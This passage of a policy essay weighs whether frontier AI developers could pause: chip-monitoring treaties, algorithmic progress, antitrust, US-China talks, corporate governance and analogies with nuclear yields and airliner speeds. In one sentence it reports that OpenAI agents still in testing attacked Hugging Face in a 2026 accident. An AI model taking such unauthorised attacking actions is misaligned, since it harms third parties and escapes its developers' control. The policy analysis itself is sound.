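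The MIRI draft treaty relies on monitoring chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones, which at first would require continuous physical access to the chips.

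Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams may take more risks when they know how far their rivals have got, since a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting only whether a developer had stayed within the agreed limit and keeping its methods and test scores secret.

### Better algorithms

If one developer stops at a given level of capability, that level gets easier for rivals to reach every year as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of capability halved about every eight months, or nearly a threefold improvement each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year.

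The following table shows how long a rival with fixed computing power would take to match a halted developer. It assumes that both start with equally good algorithms and that the rival keeps improving its own.

| Rival's computing power, compared with the halted developer's | Threefold yearly improvement | Sixfold yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 months | 5 months |
| A tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
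| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

A rival that was also buying chips would catch up sooner. If every leading developer stopped its research, algorithms would probably improve more slowly, because these companies make many of the improvements, but a single developer that stops has little effect on how fast algorithms improve.

Better algorithms also make cheating easier. At a realistic speed, the 16 chips that the MIRI treaty would leave unmonitored would take roughly four years to perform 10^24 operations, the most the treaty allows for training any model. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about five months. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would take about six weeks. The treaty limits research to prevent this, but inspectors would enforce those limits partly through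 interviews and whistleblowers. This is much less reliable than counting chips, because a new training method can fit in a short document.

### The staff letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from staff at AI developers, asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. It warned that automated research could make capability grow faster than people can understand or control, and observed that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

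Stan (2026) reported on July 28 that 1,134 AI staff had asked the US for a way to pace AI, and two days later Axios put the number at more than 1,200. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the request. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, which Axios describes as a first for a frontier developer.

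The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet or commit any company to doing so. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. He also wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Common knowledge has some value in an assurance game, because each player is more willing to stop if it knows that the others also want to. But signing requires little, and a company that intended to keep racing could have encouraged its staff to sign too.

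### Antitrust law

Companies that promise each other to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors because they often lead to higher prices or worse products. On September 18, six days after the heads of three rival companies endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. The subscribers argue that agreeing to progress more slowly than competition would require gives customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

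Amodei had expected legal trouble, and in his September essay he asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work.

The suit may be hard to win if it rests mainly on one day of public statements, since a company can agree with an essay without agreeing to a limit. The greater difficulty is that a promise firm enough to reassure a rival is also better evidence of an illegal agreement. Companies can safely make vague promises, but those do little to change what rivals expect.

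An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached Congress and regulators about an exemption broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay. "Moat-digging" means protecting a business from competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

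Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department, for example, can use a *business review letter* to tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room to cooperate than the debate over an exemption suggests.

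Sharing the results of a safety test is much easier to defend than agreeing to delay a product. Another of the Chamber's experts doubted that courts could weigh safety against harm to competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers in that case had refused to bid against each other on price, and the Court rejected their defence that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

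Governments could avoid the problem by setting the limits themselves, because companies that obey the same law are not colluding. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation, or even for an exemption. But President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, so companies had no law to rely on and still could not safely make a firm agreement among themselves.

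### Talks between the United States and China

A law that bound every American developer would still leave Chinese ones free to continue. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

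Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

None of these measures limits training or lets either country inspect the other's data centres, so they fall far short of a treaty like Plan A's. A rule about military decisions restricts how armies use AI, but not how capable it becomes. The incident channel may be more useful. If each government learned promptly about the other's accidents, both might come to fear losing control more than losing the race, which makes a joint pause stable in the model of Roussel and colleagues. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks getting companies and countries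 to slow down could be even harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

A developer can also reduce the pressure on a leader by leaving the race. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to do this if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first: "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would typically do so once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this clause as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

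Such a promise could help a great deal if the closest rival made it. Suppose a leader is two months ahead of OpenAI and six months ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI withdrew, the leader could spend an extra four months on safety without losing first place, even if the rest of the field continued.

But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and shared its values. The trigger is also unclear in a close race, since two companies could each have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years and each believe it was ahead. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

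It is unclear whether the promise still holds. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, does not include it, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Yet in June the charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact. In the new principles, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could involve a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first.

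### What a leader loses by stopping

The same charter also gives a reason to continue, saying that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society because advocacy alone would not be enough. Amodei's objection to stopping relies on a similar worry about leaving frontier AI development to others.

The worry has some basis, because researchers learn most about dangerous behaviour from the models that show it, and governments are likely to pay more attention to a company that builds such models. But a developer doesn't lose this influence as soon as it stops. If it has a six-month lead, it will still have one of the best models for about six months, and it can keep studying and selling that model for longer. It would lose much of its influence during a halt of several years, especially if algorithms kept improving at the rates above.

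Stopping can also influence rivals directly. In the first game, the developers chose at the same time. Suppose instead that one stops first and the other can see this. A rival with the payoffs in the table would then stop too, because it would get 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing. The first developer may not be sure that its rival has those payoffs. If it continues, the rival will too, and both will get −3. If it stops, and *r* is the chance that the rival follows, its expected payoff is 6*r* − 5(1 − *r*), which is better than −3 when *r* is above 18%. That is far below the two-thirds it needed when neither could see the other's choice.

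With several rivals, *r* is the chance that all of them stop too, which could easily be less than 18%. Rivals must also be able to see that the stop is real. Outsiders could not tell how much Anthropic had lost through its six-week training delay, so rivals had little reason to treat it as a sacrifice. A developer could lower its risk by promising to stop only if named rivals also stopped, though regulators might see this as an invitation to collude.

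The argument from influence is weaker when a developer pushes the frontier forward. Each advance shows rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry, and Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a lead makes the world safer only because the leader uses it to take precautions. A company that uses a four-month lead to start its next model sooner gains no safety from being ahead.

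A developer that wants influence without speeding up the race could match the best rival model and not go beyond it. It could still study most of the dangerous behaviour that advanced models show, and it would keep most of its standing with governments. If every leading developer followed this policy, the frontier would stop moving, even though none had promised to stop. But companies keep their strongest models private for months, so each might wrongly believe that another had moved ahead and race to catch up. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees at every company could correct such mistakes without revealing how any of the models worked.

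## Commercial pressures and the record of other technologies

If customers would not pay enough for the next model to cover its cost, developers would stop without an agreement. Each would be acting in its own interest, so it would not have to trust its rivals or decide how dangerous the model was. But a developer's revenue from a model may not match the model's benefit to society, so developers who stop for commercial reasons might do so at too low or too high a level of capability.

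### Products that outrun their customers

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the business scholar Clayton Christensen asked why well-run companies lose markets to cheaper and apparently worse products. In the industries he studied, engineers improved products faster than customers' needs grew, so the products eventually did more than most buyers could use. Christensen calls this "performance oversupply" in the chapter "Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle."

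One of Christensen's examples is the disk drive. In the late 1980s, makers of desktop computers switched to a smaller drive that held less data and cost more per megabyte. The smaller drive had come to hold enough data for a desktop computer, and after that the makers cared more about saving space. Christensen thought that once buyers have enough performance, they tend to choose by reliability, then by convenience and finally by price.

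MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* breaks the theory into four elements: leading companies keep improving their products, the products overshoot what customers need, a cheaper kind of product appears, and the leaders flounder. In its survey of experts on 77 of the theory's standard cases, only about one in ten cases fitted all four. It also notes that customers' needs vary, so a product can be more than enough for some buyers while others still want something better.

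Even where Christensen's theory holds, it doesn't predict that leading companies will stop improving their products. The leaders he studied kept making improvements for their most demanding customers, who paid the most, and left everyone else to cheaper rivals. If AI followed this pattern, most people might settle for cheap models while a few developers kept raising capability for the most demanding customers.

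### Whether customers have enough

Amazon released a model called Ergo on December 1, 2026, and let anyone download its weights. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, reports that Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus's.

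Amazon (2026) also compared the models on other kinds of work. All the scores below come from tests that Amazon ran itself.

| Model | Coding | Very long tasks | Professional work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.3 | 60.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.8 | 44.9 | 87.5 |
| Ergo | 65.4 | 20.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (previous generation) | 55.3 | 7.3 | 83.3 |
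| Claude Opus 4.8 (previous generation) | 40.8 | 5.7 | 86.5 |

The last column looks like oversupply. Opus 4.8 does about as well as Ergo and slightly better than Fable 5.2, so a business that wants help with this kind of work could reasonably choose by price. The test may also have become too easy to show differences between good models. On very long tasks, however, Fable scores more than three times as high as Ergo. That gap is more believable because Amazon published it despite having an incentive to choose tests that flattered its own model.

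Whether the better model is worth its price depends on what a failure costs. Ergo averaged $1.41 per task on the coding test, so Opus, at ten times the cost, would average about $14. For an extra $12.70 per task, a company gets 20 more successes in every hundred tasks. The extra spending is worthwhile if each failure costs more than about $64, or roughly 40 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, and many failures in professional software do.

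The company could also try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus, as long as it can recognise them. If Opus can do everything Ergo can, this costs about $6.30 per task and succeeds as often as using Opus for everything. Opus would then get about a third of the work, so Anthropic would lose two-thirds of its revenue from these tasks even though the customer still needed its model. Falling revenue therefore doesn't prove that customers have all the capability they want.

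In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the programmer Adam Bien had Ergo and Opus each prepare links and a summary for a podcast episode. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, and Opus cost $1.04. Both finished in under four minutes and picked the same title. Opus found 32 working links to Ergo's 20, and it asked before mentioning something personal about the guest that Ergo included without asking. Bien thought these differences justified Opus's higher price. He ran each model only once, but the results suggest how small the differences can be on everyday jobs, and why some customers will still pay for them.

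Businesses as a whole have been slow to profit from AI. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is consistent with Christensen's theory, in which a market may be unable to absorb an improvement even when people would benefit from it. But the 37% figure doesn't measure how much companies gained, so it would not change if a company's gain from AI rose from 1% of its profits to 10%. The survey also doesn't show whether the other companies have more capability than they need or are waiting for AI that makes fewer mistakes.

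OpenAI's revenue also levelled off. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that it was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI said it was "rapidly growing", and its third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. Revenue may have been flat for those two months because customers already had as much AI as they needed, because OpenAI had lost customers to rivals, or because it was short of chips.

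Anthropic's results suggest that customers still notice quality. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when users disliked several Opus models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If customers already had more capability than they could use, a modest drop in quality should not have mattered much.

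### Spending that has to be earned back

Bloomberg calculated that by late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centres, equipment, energy and leases. Some of the leases run for 30 years, and some of the spending is unrelated to AI. Spread over ten years, the total would still come to $300 billion a year, or six times OpenAI's annual revenue.

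The companies that own these data centres need customers to use them, but not necessarily with ever more capable models, because the chips can both train new models and run existing ones. Fried notes that Amazon can give Ergo away and still make money by running it. Halting capability growth might suit such a company quite well if people kept finding new uses for existing models.

Developers whose business depends on selling the best model have less room to stop. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. To pay for that, Anthropic has to grow several times larger, and its prices depend on staying ahead of cheaper rivals. That lead can disappear within a generation. In the table above, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both from the generation just before the current one, already score lower on Amazon's coding test than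 a model that anyone can download.

If all the leading developers stopped together, however, they might make more money. Suppose each has revenue of $20 billion a year from its best model and spends $10 billion a year on replacing it. If they all keep building, each keeps its customers and makes a profit of $10 billion, compared with $20 billion if they all stop. But if one stops alone, its revenue might fall to $5 billion as customers leave.

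EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* suggests that a slowdown appeals to overstretched AI companies partly because it would let them recover what they have spent, while costly safety standards and limits on chip exports kept smaller competitors from catching up. It adds that a safety pause could be "a convenient public reason" for a plateau in performance. That point is weak, because the loss and test scores of 2026 show little sign of a plateau. The financial motive is plausible, and it is one reason regulators distrust agreements between these companies. But a motive to profit doesn't make a pause a bad idea, and the profits would last only if the makers of cheap models stopped too.

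Developers also have a commercial reason to build more capable models for their own use. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's plan as using its models to build better ones, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Even if no customer wanted a more capable model, a developer could use one to cut its research costs and make cheaper versions of its existing products.

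### Who inside a company could stop

A chief executive who wanted to stop would have to answer to a board, which answers to whoever elects it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed unusual corporate structures so that investors can't simply overrule them.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, says the company must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people it affects and the responsible development of AI. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including electing the remaining directors.

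Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the seven founders each hold about 240 million ordinary shares, together around 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes and would keep the 50.1% of votes even after doing so. If most of them can't agree, the special share follows the votes of the public shareholders. That share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement.

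Public shareholders therefore could not vote to make Anthropic continue. They could still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and keep employees it pays partly in stock.

The trust could not order a stop either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so they would have to work through the directors they elect. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

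So if Anthropic stopped, it would most likely be because its founders wanted to. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down on its own. A month later, Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait and the six-week training delay, so its management was free to make at least small sacrifices.

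OpenAI gives people outside the business more formal power. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and appoints all its directors. A special class of stock would preserve this control even if the Foundation sold its stake, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). Directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' profits, when deciding safety and security questions, under commitments described in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

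The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested delays to models twice and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI. But the chief executive or a delegate normally decides on releases, and the committee has to intervene to change the decision. The campaign found no public evidence that the committee, which consists of part-time board members, has its own staff. The *OpenAI Report Card*, by other critics, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation also has a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, so even its charitable work depends on the company's success.

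Halting a release would not necessarily prevent an accident like the one in 2026. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and no customer had access to them. OpenAI's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, says the company will stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of danger in certain fields. Not For Private Gain objects that a newer policy, written to comply with Californian and European law, omits this commitment. OpenAI paused some of its work when Astra approached that level in hacking, then resumed its largest training run on August 28. So far these rules have led to pauses, and they do not require OpenAI to consider whether its models are already good enough.

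### Nuclear yields after 1961

Governments and companies have sometimes stopped increasing a quantity that once seemed to measure progress, such as the explosive yield of nuclear weapons. In October 1961, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, equivalent to 50 million tonnes of TNT and more than three times the yield of the largest American test. Its designers had planned for 100 megatons but halved the yield to reduce fallout. No country has tested a larger bomb since.

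The bomb weighed about 27 tonnes, so only a specially modified aircraft could carry it. Its extra yield was mostly wasted, because the distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows only with the cube root of the yield. Fifty one-megaton bombs destroy about 3.7 times as much area as one 50-megaton bomb. Against a buried missile silo, accuracy matters more than yield, because a warhead that lands half as far away needs only an eighth of the yield. The American Titan II missile of 1963 carried one warhead of about nine megatons. The more accurate Minuteman III of 1970 carried three, each with less than a fiftieth of that yield.

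American planners also tried to work out how many weapons were enough. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon during the 1960s, published one calculation in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). If 400 one-megaton warheads reached the Soviet Union, they would destroy 76% of its industry and kill 30% of its people. If 800 did, they would destroy 77% and kill 39%. The Pentagon judged that 400 were enough to deter an attack, so it had little reason to pay for 800.

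In January 1969, a reporter asked the new president, Richard Nixon, whether he wanted nuclear superiority over the Soviet Union or only parity. Nixon said he preferred "sufficiency". His administration took this to mean, among other things, that the United States could retaliate after any attack and that the Soviet Union would have no reason to strike first in a crisis. When asked what the word meant, David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, reportedly said that it was a good word for a speech and meant nothing more.

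The arms race continued, but effort moved to accuracy, submarines and missiles with several warheads, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. A 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side but not the number of warheads on each missile, which made adding warheads more attractive. By the mid-1980s, the two countries had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them. Both had weapons with enough yield but still wanted more destructive power overall, and the number of warheads fell only with arms control and the end of the Cold War.

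### Airliner speeds after Concorde

For the first half-century of air travel, newer airliners were nearly always faster. A typical one flew at about 300 km/h in the late 1930s and at about 900 km/h by the early 1960s. Most people in the industry expected supersonic airliners to come next. During the 1960s, airlines took options on more than 70 Concordes, which Britain and France were building to fly at twice the speed of sound.

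Nearly all of those airlines backed out in the early 1970s. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and on an Atlantic crossing Concorde burned roughly as much fuel as a Boeing 747 carrying about four times as many passengers. Its sonic boom led the United States to ban civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out many of the most profitable routes. Only British Airways and Air France ever flew it. They retired it in 2003, after a crash in 2000 that killed 113 people, a fall in demand for air travel and Airbus's decision to stop supporting it.

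Passengers also gained less from each increase in speed. At a steady 300 km/h, the 5,600 km from London to New York would take almost 19 hours. Flying at 900 km/h saves more than 12 of those hours. Flying at Concorde's speed saves fewer than four more, and doubling Concorde's speed would save just over one more. Faster planes also don't reduce the time people spend getting to the airport.

Airlines showed by what they bought that 900 km/h was fast enough, without anyone declaring it so. In 2001 Boeing offered them the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown 15 to 20% faster than other airliners. They preferred lower fuel bills, so Boeing dropped it and designed the 787, which flies at ordinary speeds and uses about 20% less fuel than the aircraft it replaces. Since the first jets, engineers have put most of their effort into making airliners cheaper to fly, safer and longer in range.

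### How far AI resembles these technologies

AI developers have already made similar changes on some measures. They rely less on sheer computation in training than they used to, and Ergo competes on price and speed. But capability kept rising, as it did in the move from large warheads to accurate ones. The freeze on launchers also shows how limiting a single measure can redirect effort, which is the main worry about a cap on pretraining loss.

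The aviation case is closer to what supporters of stopping want, because airlines declined a more capable product that engineers knew how to build. They could do so because speed benefits a passenger in only one way, and each increase helps less than the last. AI capability covers many tasks. A model may be more than good enough for writing emails and still fail at most very long projects, so if demand for one use levels off, as demand for speed did, developers have a reason to move on to another use, where they can find new customers.

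Stopping was also easier when a rival's progress posed little threat. An airline lost little if a competitor flew Concorde, because most passengers still wanted the cheaper ticket. Nuclear planners could settle for a sufficient arsenal because a country that can retaliate after any attack doesn't need to match every weapon its enemy has. Nobody has identified a comparable level of AI capability that would keep a developer or a government secure whatever its rivals built. Unlike a faster airliner, a more capable model also helps to design its successor.

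Even the stop in aviation may be temporary. In January 2025, a test aircraft built by the American company Boom flew faster than sound, and in June President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. Airlines gave up speed because it cost too much, and cheaper or quieter aircraft could bring it back. A developer that stopped because the next model cost too much might resume much sooner, given how fast algorithms improve.
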